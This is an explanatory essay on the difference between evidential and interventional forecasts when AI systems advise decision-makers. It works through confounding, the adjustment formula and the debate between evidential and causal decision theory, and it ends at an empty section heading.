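# Evidential and interventional forecasts in AI advice on decisions

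## What is the difference between an evidential and an interventional forecast?

Many people facing a decision now ask an AI system what will happen if they take a particular action. A company's board, for example, might ask whether the firm will survive the next three years if the board replaces the chief executive. Here the AI system is the advisor and the board is the decider. The natural answer is a probability, but the question can be read in two ways, and a careful advisor could give a different probability for each.

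An evidential forecast, P(Y | A), is the probability of an outcome Y given the news that someone took action A. A company's board might use one to learn how firms that replace their chief executives fare. An interventional forecast, P(Y | do(A)), is the probability of Y if someone brings A about from outside, leaving aside the usual causes of A. The board might use one to learn how a firm would fare if it got a new chief executive regardless of the circumstances that usually lead boards to make the change.

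For example, people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, so learning that a stranger flew business class is a reason to think the stranger is well off. But buying the ticket does not make anyone rich, as the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out. Andy Kitchen gave a similar example in his 2026 PyCon DE talk, *On Interventional Generalisation*. White teeth suggest that a person does not smoke, so seeing them lowers the estimated probability of cancer, but whitening a smoker's teeth does not change the smoker's risk.

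An "if" sentence in ordinary English can have either an evidential or an interventional reading. Günther (2022), in *Causal and Evidential Conditionals*, discusses a king whose flag flies whenever he is in his castle. An observer who sees the bare flagpole might say that if the flag had been up, the king would have been at home. This is right as a remark about evidence but wrong as one about causes, since hoisting the flag would not bring the king back. Günther gives each reading its own truth conditions and finds that grammatical mood ("if it is" against "if it were") does not distinguish them. So an advisor cannot rely on the wording of a user's "if" to tell which forecast the user wants.

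### A worked example

In an invented population of 1,000 firms, half are in trouble that only insiders know about, such as a large customer being about to leave. Troubled firms replace their chief executive 80% of the time, and healthy firms 20% of the time. Among troubled firms, the probability of survival is 0.50 with a replacement and 0.40 without one. Among healthy firms, it is 0.95 with a replacement and 0.90 without one.

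| Kind of firm | Chief executive | Firms | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled | Replaced | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Troubled | Kept | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Healthy | Replaced | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Healthy | Kept | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |

The evidential forecasts are the survival rates in the two groups formed by the firms' own choices. Of the 500 firms that replaced their chief executive, 295 survived (0.59), and of the 500 that did not, 400 survived (0.80). Learning that a firm replaced its chief executive therefore lowers its forecast chance of survival.

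If every firm replaced its chief executive, 250 of the 500 troubled firms and 475 of the 500 healthy ones would survive, so the interventional forecast for replacement is 725 in 1,000, or 0.725. If every firm kept its chief executive, 200 troubled and 450 healthy firms would survive, which gives a forecast of 0.65. The ranking is now reversed, because replacement lowers the evidential forecast by 21 percentage points but raises the interventional forecast by 7.5.

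In this example, replacement helps both kinds of firm, one by ten points and the other by five. It looks harmful in the totals only because four in five of the firms that replace are troubled, compared with one in five of those that do not. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

Both pairs of numbers are correct. A lender who learns that a firm has replaced its chief executive, and knows nothing else about the firm, should put its chance of survival at 0.59. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree about whether a board should act on the evidential pair or the interventional pair. EDT ranks actions by expected value computed from P(Y | A), while CDT ranks them by what they would cause.

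### Confounders and the do-operator

Hidden trouble is a confounder in this example because it influences both which action the decider takes and the outcome. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) gives three conditions for a confounder. It is a cause of the outcome, it is associated with the action, and it is not a consequence of the action. The third condition matters because many consequences of an action also meet the first two but need quite different treatment.

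A causal diagram makes such assumptions explicit. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it may influence directly. The diagram for the firms has arrows from trouble to replacement, from trouble to survival, and from replacement to survival. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the strong claims in a diagram lie in the arrows its author leaves out. An arrow allows for a direct influence of any size, including none, whereas a missing arrow means that there is no direct influence. The diagram for the firms has no arrow from replacement to trouble, so it assumes that changing the chief executive does not create the trouble in question.

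Each variable in the diagram has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from unexplained background factors. Pearl defines the operator do(A) as replacing the equation for A with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. On the diagram, this erases every arrow that points into A. P(Y | do(A)) is the probability of Y in the altered model. P(Y | A) comes from ordinary conditioning, which keeps the original model and considers only the cases in which A occurred.

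In *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of a 2016 statistics primer, Judea Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell illustrate the difference with ice cream. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so low sales are evidence of low crime. If someone shuts all the ice cream shops, however, sales no longer depend on temperature. In a causal diagram, this removes the arrow from temperature to sales and leaves nothing connecting sales with crime, so low sales are no longer evidence of low crime.

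*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that intervening and conditioning differ, using a model in which a hidden coin determines both the action and the outcome. If the coin is fair, learning that the action occurred makes the outcome certain, while forcing the action leaves the outcome's probability at one half. The difference grows as the coin becomes less likely to produce the action, and can approach one.

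Some writers doubt that causal questions need an operator outside ordinary probability. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities of a certain kind, and *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) defends the view in its title. This dispute is about how to formalize causal questions. A larger probability model can include firms left to themselves as well as firms on which somebody imposes a replacement, and one can then condition on the replacement being imposed. The result still differs from conditioning on replacement among firms left to themselves, so 0.725 and 0.59 are still answers to different questions.

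### The adjustment formula

Outsiders can rarely impose a new chief executive on 1,000 firms to see what happens. They usually have observational data, which are records of cases in which people chose their actions for their own reasons. The adjustment formula shows how to get an interventional forecast from such records when they include the confounder. Let z run over the possible values of the confounder, here "troubled" and "healthy". Then

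P(Y | do(A)) = Σ_z P(Y | A, z) P(z).

For each kind of case, the formula takes the probability of the outcome among cases where the action occurred. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each by that kind's share of the whole population.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the formula from what an intervention leaves unchanged. Erasing the arrow from trouble to replacement does not change how many firms are in trouble, so P(z) stays the same. It also does not change how a firm of a given kind responds to a new chief executive, so P(Y | A, z) stays the same. But it removes the link between trouble and replacement, so a firm with a new chief executive is no more or less likely to have been in trouble than any other firm. The average should therefore weight each kind of firm by its share of the population. This gives 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725 for replacing the chief executive and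 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.65 for keeping the current one.

The evidential forecast is an average of the same survival rates with different weights:

P(Y | A) = Σ_z P(Y | A, z) P(z | A).

Here the weights are the shares of troubled and healthy firms among those that took the action. For replacement they are 0.8 and 0.2, so the forecast is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59. The two forecasts differ only because the evidential one uses P(z | A) as its weights and the interventional one uses P(z).

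Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the formula to an invented drug trial with 700 patients, in which women take the drug far more often than men and recover less often than men with or without it. Overall, about 78% of those who took the drug recovered, against 83% of those who did not. Adjusting for sex reverses the comparison, with 83.2% expected to recover if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did.

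The formula is valid only for a suitable choice of z. Any z that meets Pearl's back-door criterion is suitable. The criterion requires that z contain nothing the action influences, directly or indirectly, and that z block every path in the diagram that connects the action with the outcome and starts with an arrow into the action. Such paths can make the action and the outcome associated even if the action has no effect. The records must also contain some cases of the action for every value of z. If no healthy firm had ever replaced its chief executive, there would be no survival rate for healthy firms that did so to put into the average.

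The criterion can be met even when a confounder is not recorded. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a drug study that did not record patients' social status, which affects both whether they take the drug and how much they weigh. Adjusting for weight is enough, because apart from its effect on who takes the drug, status affects recovery only through weight.

Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. Suppose a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, and researchers measure blood pressure at the end of the trial. Comparing only patients with equal final blood pressure would remove part of the benefit they want to measure. Timing is a rough guide to which variables to adjust for. As *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* notes, anything measured before the decision may be a confounder, while a later measurement cannot have influenced the decision. Even so,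 an analysis could mislead badly if it left out an unrecorded fever that affected both how much aspirin a patient took and how well it worked.

In the chief-executive example, the same table supports opposite advice depending on whether the trouble comes before or after the decision. If the numbers stay the same but the "trouble" is a crisis that comes after the decision, and replacing the chief executive raises its chance from 20% to 80%, then the crisis is a consequence of replacement. If nothing else links replacement to survival, no adjustment is needed, and the interventional forecasts are 0.59 with replacement and 0.80 without.

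Records that leave out trouble altogether are even less informative. They would show only that half the firms replaced their chief executive, that 59% of these survived, and that 80% of the others did. The records would be the same whether hidden trouble led firms to replace their chief executive or there were no confounders and replacement itself was harmful. No number of further records of the same kind could distinguish these two cases. Pearl calls a causal quantity identifiable when any two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the same data must give the same value for it. In Pearl's account, every causal conclusion from observational data depends on at least one causal assumption that those data cannot test, and a larger sample does not make the conclusion less sensitive to that assumption.

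The firms are a typical case. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, in almost all causal models of this type, observational data alone do not determine interventional quantities. Adding knowledge of the causal diagram is often enough to determine them.

### When the two forecasts agree

The two forecasts are equal whenever the action gives no information about anything else that affects the outcome. Randomisation, which means choosing the action by chance with known probabilities, ensures this. If a coin flip decides which firms replace their chief executive, half the firms in each group will be troubled, apart from sampling error. The weights P(z | A) then equal P(z), and the evidential forecast for replacement becomes 0.725. A die that picked one firm in six would work just as well,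 because the chance of replacement still would not depend on whether a firm was troubled. Randomisation also protects against confounders that nobody has thought of.

The forecasts also agree once the advisor knows every confounder and conditions on it. Suppose the board tells the advisor that its firm is in trouble. Among troubled firms, the decision to replace is no further evidence about the firm's condition, so both forecasts are 0.50 with replacement and 0.40 without. For a healthy firm, both are 0.95 with replacement and 0.90 without. An interventional forecast can use such facts if they were settled before the action. It leaves out the further inference from the action to its causes.

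Partial knowledge of a firm's condition may not be enough to correct the ranking. Suppose a warning sign, such as late payments to suppliers, appears in 90% of troubled firms and 10% of healthy ones, and has no influence of its own on replacement or survival. Among firms with the sign, 90% are troubled. The interventional forecasts of survival for such a firm are 0.545 with replacement and 0.45 without. The evidential forecasts are about 0.51 with replacement and 0.55 without, so the ranking is still reversed. A firm that keeps its chief executive despite the sign is more likely to be healthy, which raises the evidential forecast for firms that don't replace.

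An interventional forecast is only as definite as the description of the action, and even a perfect experiment shows only the effect of the particular intervention it tests. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell assume that an intervention has no side effects, meaning that it affects later events only through the value it sets. But patients forced to take a drug against their religious objections may respond differently from patients who simply receive it, and a chief executive whom a court imposes on a firm may have less authority than one whom the board picked. FutureSearch, which has used an AI forecaster as an adviser on donations, ran into a related problem. It wrote on its blog that it had been wrong to think of the causal forecast of a donation as a single, well-defined thing. The forecast depends on whether the donor gives anonymously, whether the effect on later funders is included, and whether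 the donor also plans to advise the recipient.

### Counterfactuals about past cases

A third kind of question, the counterfactual, looks similar but is harder. It concerns a single past case whose outcome is already known. For example, if a troubled firm replaced its chief executive and failed, would it have survived under the old one? *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the three kinds of question as rungs on a ladder, an arrangement that Pearl made popular. The lowest rung is seeing (how does observing one thing change one's belief about another?), the middle is doing (if I take an aspirin, will my headache go?), and the top is imagining (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?).

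The interventional forecasts are not enough to answer the question about the failed firm, even though every number in the table is exact. Of every 100 troubled firms, 50 would fail with a new chief executive and 40 would survive with the old one. All 40 might be among the 50, in which case 80% of the firms that failed after a replacement would have survived without it. Or none might be, because every firm that would survive under the old chief executive would also survive under a new one. The probability that the replacement caused this firm to fail could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.80.

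To narrow the range, we need to know how individual firms respond. With a full set of equations, we can infer the background factors of the particular case from what happened, change the action, and then calculate the new outcome with those factors unchanged.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the line between doing and imagining has no good justification, since a claim about what would happen under an intervention already resembles a counterfactual. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) replies that the two require different information. With suitable data, the causal diagram alone is often enough to work out interventional probabilities, whereas counterfactuals generally depend on the exact form of the causal laws, as in the case of the failed firm. A board that is still deciding does not need the counterfactual answer, because it has no outcome yet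 to explain.

### Proper scoring rules

The usual tool for grading either kind of forecast against what happens is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the rule to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. If the true probability is q, reporting q gives the lowest expected penalty, q(1 − q). A report that is off by some amount adds the square of that amount, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01 on average,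 as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) works out. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, grades them with this score.

A proper score rewards honest forecasts on the cases it grades, but those cases may be self-selected. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that if a forecast can depend on some observed fact, the average penalty is lowest exactly when the forecaster reports the conditional probability of the outcome given that fact. If the fact is that a firm chose to replace its chief executive, the best report is 0.59, with an expected penalty of about 0.242. A forecaster who reports the correct interventional forecast of 0.725 for the same firms can expect a penalty of about 0.260. If a coin flip had decided which firms replaced their chief executives, 0.725 would have been the best report.

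## Which of the two should guide a choice, according to decision theory?

A board with both pairs of forecasts from the chief-executive example still has to decide which pair to act on. If it cares only about survival, the evidential pair (0.59 with a replacement, 0.80 without) favours keeping the chief executive, and the interventional pair (0.725 with, 0.65 without) favours a replacement. Evidentialists, who defend EDT, and causalists, who defend CDT, agree that a rational decider multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and picks the action with the highest total, but they disagree about which probability to use.

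### The two formulas

The usual formula for EDT, which Stern gives in *The Chances of Choices*, comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

V(A) = Σ_S P(S | A) u(A, S).

Here S ranges over the possible states of the world, and u(A, S) is the value to the decider of doing A in state S. Philosophers often call V(A) the news value of A because it measures how welcome it would be to learn that one had done A.

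CDT replaces P(S | A) with a probability that reflects what A would bring about. With the do-operator, the formula becomes

U(A) = Σ_S P(S | do(A)) u(A, S).

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, compares this version with Jeffrey's. The founders of CDT wrote before Pearl introduced the do-operator. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing an act should ask what would happen if they performed it. They replace P(O | A) with the probability that the sentence "if I were to do A, outcome O would follow" is true.

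That works only if there is always a definite fact about what would follow from a choice, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both have probability zero. The bet then gets a value of zero, the same as declining it, even though it is sure to lose money.

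David Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided this problem with a different formula:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) V(A & K).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, each K in Skyrms's version is a full description of the factors the decider cannot influence. In Lewis's version, each K is a hypothesis about how the things the decider cares about depend causally on the available acts. The formula has the same form as the adjustment formula, whereas EDT weights the same values by P(K | A). Gallow proves that the main versions of CDT agree in many circumstances, for instance when what each act would lead to is always definite.

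### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case in which the two formulas conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The decider can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the decider would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the decider would take both.

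Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, works through the case with a predictor who is right about 99% of the time. The news values are

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT therefore ranks taking one box far ahead of taking both. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher news value as long as it raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a predictor who was right only 50.1% of the time would be accurate enough.

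Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the interventional forecast for the million is the same number, p, whichever option the decider takes. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of p.

This is an argument from dominance: one option is better than the other in every possible state, so one should choose it. Such arguments can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, and concludes that he should not study. Both camps reject this reasoning because whether he passes is not independent of whether he studies. For a dominance argument to hold, evidentialists require that the act be no evidence about the states,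 while causalists require only that it not influence them. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not influence the contents of the box but is evidence about them, so the dominance argument convinces only people who already think that causal independence is enough.

Causalists also have arguments that don't depend on this principle. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the decider to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. An evidentialist can reply that the friend has more evidence, and that people should act on the evidence they have themselves. That is usually a good reply, but here the decider already knows what the friend would advise.

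EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose somebody will reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice unless the decider pays $100,000. Once the contents are known, EDT also ranks taking both boxes first. An evidentialist who expects to see the contents therefore expects to take both boxes, and so expects the opaque box to be empty. Refusing to pay has a news value of $11,000, while paying and then taking one box has a news value of $890,000. The evidentialist therefore pays, although the payment does not change what is in the box.

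Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which neither choice earns an extra $1,000. The decider may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, which contain the same amount of money. Both contain $100 if the predictor expected the decider to choose Lefty, and $10 if it expected Righty. The decider is certain that the prediction is right. Lefty therefore has a news value of $100 and Righty of $10, so an evidentialist would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A bystander who could see into the boxes would consider this a waste, since Righty contains just as much. Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", and this case illustrates the charge more clearly than Newcomb's problem does.

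### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists argue that if causalists reasoned better, they would end up richer. Instead, nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with a thousand, while nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million.

Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* argues that causalists never had a chance at the million, because the box that could have held it was already empty when they chose. The predictor had reserved the money for irrational people. On this view, one-boxers' choice did not make them rich, just as business-class passengers' tickets did not make them wealthy.

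Lewis did not think this reply should convince an evidentialist. Causalists would like both sides to accept that a good enough predictor could reward irrational choices on any theory of rationality. Lewis tests this by imagining a predictor who announces that it will put a million in the box for people who make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If the decider believes the announcement, that choice becomes strong evidence of a million and is therefore rational under EDT, so such a predictor is impossible. An evidentialist can therefore consistently hold that rational people never foresee ending up poorer than irrational ones, and a causalist can consistently deny it. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument does not settle the dispute.

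In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a causalist character concludes that the mark of rationality is how much wealth a person's choices create over the long run, not how much the person ends up with. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes gets the decider $1,000 more than taking one would have. A causalist can also agree that it would be wise to become the sort of person who takes one box, given the chance before the predictor acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this position, on which it is rational to cultivate the disposition but not to act on it.

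A different case is more awkward for causalists than for evidentialists. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suzie cannot influence the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so CDT ranks it first. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses. Choosing the sure loss hardly seems rational, even though the argument for it is the same as the one for taking both boxes.

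Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Lewis was right to fault EDT for recommending acts because they would be good news, rather than for what they would cause, but wrong to use Newcomb's problem to show this. They note that other theories, such as functional decision theory, also recommend taking one box but don't share this flaw. A person's answer to Newcomb's problem is therefore a poor guide to whether they would accept EDT in general.

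### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Cases without a predictor are closer to the questions people ask advisors. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, and that smoking was harmless. They were wrong, but suppose they had been right. (Philosophers often replace the gene with a brain lesion, hence the name "smoking lesion".) The textbook chapter gives the following values for a person who enjoys smoking a little and dreads cancer.

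| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

Suppose the probability of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers. The news value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and the news value of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. EDT therefore seems to favour giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid a sign of cancer. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1, because smoking does not affect the chance of cancer. Most people find the causalist answer far more convincing here than in Newcomb's problem.

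*Egan and Agents* quotes an example from Price that does not involve an imaginary gene. In the story, people discover that chocolate does not cause migraine, and that the bodily state preceding a migraine leads people to eat chocolate. This is good news for chocolate lovers, because there is no longer any point in giving chocolate up.

Evidentialists usually answer with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), then a person deciding whether to smoke can already feel whether they have the craving. The craving is evidence of the gene, and it "screens off" smoking from the gene, meaning that once the person has taken the craving into account, smoking adds no further evidence.

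Suppose people with the craving have a 0.8 chance of cancer whether they smoke or not, and people without it have a 0.2 chance. For someone with the craving, smoking has a news value of −7 and abstaining −8. For someone without it, the values are −1 and −2. Smoking's value is higher by 1 in both cases, as it is under CDT.

Eells thought that the same reasoning leads an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably bases the prediction on the decider's beliefs and desires. A decider who knows these well enough learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice, so the only difference between the options is the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes.

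The tickle defence depends on how much deciders know about themselves and on how the correlation arises. Some causes of a choice may never produce a feeling the decider can notice. Stern points out that the defence also fails if the predictor takes account of whether people follow through on their inclinations. The inclination then no longer screens off the choice, so the final act is still evidence about what is in the box. In ordinary medical cases, however, the defence makes the objection much weaker, because the figure of 0.8 describes a smoker about whom nothing else is known, and most people know more than that about themselves.

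### Treating patients from records

Critics of EDT have raised a similar objection using HAART, a combination drug treatment for HIV. Suppose that in a hospital's records, patients who received HAART died more often than those who did not, because doctors gave it to the sickest patients. A doctor who put the recorded death rates straight into Jeffrey's formula would withhold a treatment that saves lives.

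Evidentialists reply that the formula should use the probability that this patient will die, given that this doctor prescribes the drug and everything else she knows. She knows why the treated patients in the records did worse. She may also have examined her own patient, in which case she learns nothing new about how sick the patient is from her decision to prescribe. On this account, using the recorded death rate is a statistical error under any theory of choice, because it treats the patient as a random draw from the patients whom other doctors chose to treat.

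The critics then ask how an evidentialist would find the right number. In a harder version of the case, chance decides which of 100 patients receive HAART at the start. Later, doctors measure the patients' vital signs and use them to decide who receives HAART in a second round. Some patients then die. The vital signs are a confounder for the second treatment, so an analysis cannot ignore them. But they are also a consequence of the first treatment, so the ordinary adjustment formula would hide part of its effect. If the second decision depended only on the first treatment and the vital signs, the correct formula is

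P(death | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ_w P(death | a₀, w, a₁) P(w | a₀),

where a₀ and a₁ are the two treatment decisions and w is the state of the vital signs. The weights are the shares of patients with each state of the vital signs after the first treatment.

As with the firms, the records alone cannot show that this formula is right, because its correctness depends on the causal diagram. Critics conclude that an evidentialist who uses it is in effect a causalist. Evidentialists answer that causal diagrams, like anything else, can be supported by evidence, and that using one to estimate P(death | I prescribe) is not the same as adopting CDT. Someone who reasons this way about HAART can still take one box in Newcomb's problem, because there the choice remains evidence about the prediction even when all the causal facts are known.

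That answer works as a defence of EDT's verdict, but it removes one of the theory's original attractions. Jeffrey wanted principles of choice that did not use causal notions, and in cases like this one an evidentialist needs those notions to arrive at the probabilities.

### When there is no confounder to condition on

Vassend argues that conditioning on confounders is not always enough to reproduce causal reasoning. His example is a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes, and whose owner has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby. It seems best to leave the computer alone, because tinkering will lower the chance that it works and leaving it alone will not change that chance.

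Vassend describes a simple system of this kind. A hidden component is in one of two states, with roughly equal probability. A second component usually matches it, and the system works exactly when the two match. If they match 90% of the time, an undisturbed system works with probability 0.9. Forcing the second component into a fixed state breaks its link with the hidden one, so the two will match only about half the time. With the do-operator, both of the owner's reasons are true, because the probability that the system works stays at 0.9 if the owner does nothing and falls to about 0.5 if the owner interferes in either way.

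Under EDT the two reasons contradict each other. The overall probability that the system works is an average of its probabilities given each available act, weighted by how likely each act is. If both ways of interfering give a probability below the average, doing nothing must give one above it, so doing nothing cannot leave the probability unchanged. No confounder links the owner's act with the state of the system, so an evidentialist has nothing to condition on that would remove the conflict.

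Vassend accepts that EDT still ranks doing nothing first. This objection is that the owner cannot reach that ranking in the natural way. If the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, it seems reasonable to put the chance of a trouble-free week at about two thirds before thinking about what to do. Under EDT, that overall probability must already include the chance that the owner will tinker. If tinkering would reduce the chance of a trouble-free week from two thirds to one third, and the owner thinks there is a 10% chance of tinkering, the overall probability is 0.63.

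An evidentialist can readily accept this. The past record comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered, so it most naturally estimates the probability given that the owner does nothing. The contradiction also arises only if there is a positive probability that the owner will interfere. An owner who is certain to leave the computer alone can accept both reasons, though Lewis would say that such an owner is no longer deliberating.

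Vassend's more serious challenge concerns what evidentialists may base their probabilities on. If anything is allowed, they could set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)), and the two theories would always recommend the same choice. The HAART dispute raises the same difficulty. For EDT to be a distinct theory, its conditional probabilities must be constrained by evidence, including the evidence that one's own choice provides.

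### Is a choice an intervention?

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that evidential and causal decision theorists share a decision rule, which is to maximise expected value given the decider's action. On this view, the two camps disagree about whether the action is an intervention, and so about which event to condition on.

Stern explains the idea with the smoking gene in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. The causal diagram has arrows from the gene to smoking and from the gene to cancer. Stern adds a variable for the decider's intervention, which has an arrow to smoking and no causes in the diagram. Smoking is evidence of the gene, but intervening to make oneself smoke is not, because the intervention and the gene are connected only through their common effect, smoking. Conditioning on the intervention gives the same forecast as do(smoking), and Jeffrey's formula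 then ranks smoking first.

On this account, a person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem treats the choice as independent of the factors that the predictor used, which is an odd thing to believe about oneself given the predictor's record. Stern suggests that a causalist could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent in this way, and that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, deciders should choose as if they were intervening, even if they are fairly sure that they are not. Christopher Hitchcock's "causal decision metatheory" uses causal models more modestly, to make explicit what a decider assumes about the structure of a problem and what question the decider is asking.

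The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory to program them, yet almost nobody thinks robots have the kind of free will this requires. He also imagines that random electrical fluctuations in the muscles sometimes cause people to take one box. These fluctuations are independent of the prediction, as an intervention should be, but it would be wrong to judge the choice by what happens when a muscle twitches.

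Even if every choice is an intervention, the two theories do not always agree. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking can cause low birthweight, and so can a genetic condition with a much worse prognosis. Given the oracle's prediction, her smoking would be evidence against the genetic condition, because it could explain the low birthweight instead. Conditioning on an intervention to smoke therefore improves the forecast for the baby, although smoking would not remove the condition.

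The argument has a further gap when the decider is unsure of the objective chances. Suppose a person does not know whether they live in a population where smoking and cancer are both common or one where both are rare. Even if smoking and cancer are unrelated within each population, choosing to smoke is some evidence of living in the first population. To close the gap, Stern requires that every option have the same objective chance just before a genuine choice. A choice with chances fixed in this way cannot indicate which population the person belongs to, just as a coin flip cannot indicate which firms are in trouble. This is a demanding view of choice, since it implies that upbringing and character do not make any option more likely than another at the moment of decision.

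### Where the theories still disagree

In most practical decisions, the dispute matters less than the formulas suggest. Under EDT, the board has reason to act on the figures of 0.59 and 0.80 only if it knows as little about the firm as an outsider does. The two forecasts agree if the board knows whether the firm is in trouble, or if it is sure that hidden trouble does not influence its decision. They differ only if something the board has not taken into account affects both its choice and the firm's survival. An advisor who lacks the board's information is more likely to face this gap.

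Price thinks that evidentialists should agree with causalists in realistic cases and that taking only one box is right when the predictor is close to supernatural, because beliefs about causes should themselves depend on the conditional probabilities that guide action. If a choice remained strong evidence about the contents of the box after the decider had considered everything else, Price would call the causal relations in that case strange rather than accept that the evidential and causal relations differed.

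The two theories also disagree in some less fanciful cases, such as one involving two prisoners who think alike. Each must confess or stay silent without knowing what the other does. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, each serves 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves no time and the other serves 8 years. If each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice, the expected sentence is 4 years for a prisoner who confesses and 2.4 years for one who stays silent, so EDT favours silence. CDT favours confession, because confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does. Knowing one's own motives may not remove the correlation, because the two prisoners may reason alike from those motives to a decision.

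Voting can have the same structure. The textbook chapter describes a voter who values the better candidate's victory at 200 times the trouble of voting, but thinks a single vote has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election. The expected causal benefit of voting is then about 0.02 times the trouble. But if 1–2% of the candidate's supporters are likely to reach the same decision for the same reasons, the voter's decision is evidence about thousands of votes, and EDT probably favours voting.

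Learning more does not always make the theories agree. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern imagines a planet where one gene disposes people to smoke, an unrelated gene disposes them to lung cancer, and each also makes people short. Muggsy dislikes smoking and knows that he is short. If he does not smoke, he is less likely to have the smoking gene, so the cancer gene becomes the more likely explanation of his height. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke that he would not have if he did not know his height.

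Knowledge of the future raises a similar problem. *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes two wrapped Christmas presents, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. A reliable oracle reveals that the toy is in whichever present the decider will put a sticker on. EDT favours putting the sticker on one's own present, because doing so is evidence that the toy is inside. Gallow argues that the sticker does not cause the toy to be there, and that causalists should treat this choice as they treat the choice between Lefty and Righty.

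CDT has its own difficulty when a choice is evidence about how well it will turn out. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death has an appointment with him. Suppose Death predicts where people will go and is nearly always right. The more the man leans towards Aleppo, the more confident he should be that Death is waiting there, and the safer Damascus looks. If he then leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. Death's location is already fixed, but the man's interventional forecast for each city changes every time he changes his mind.

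## Does it matter that the advisor is not the one who decides?

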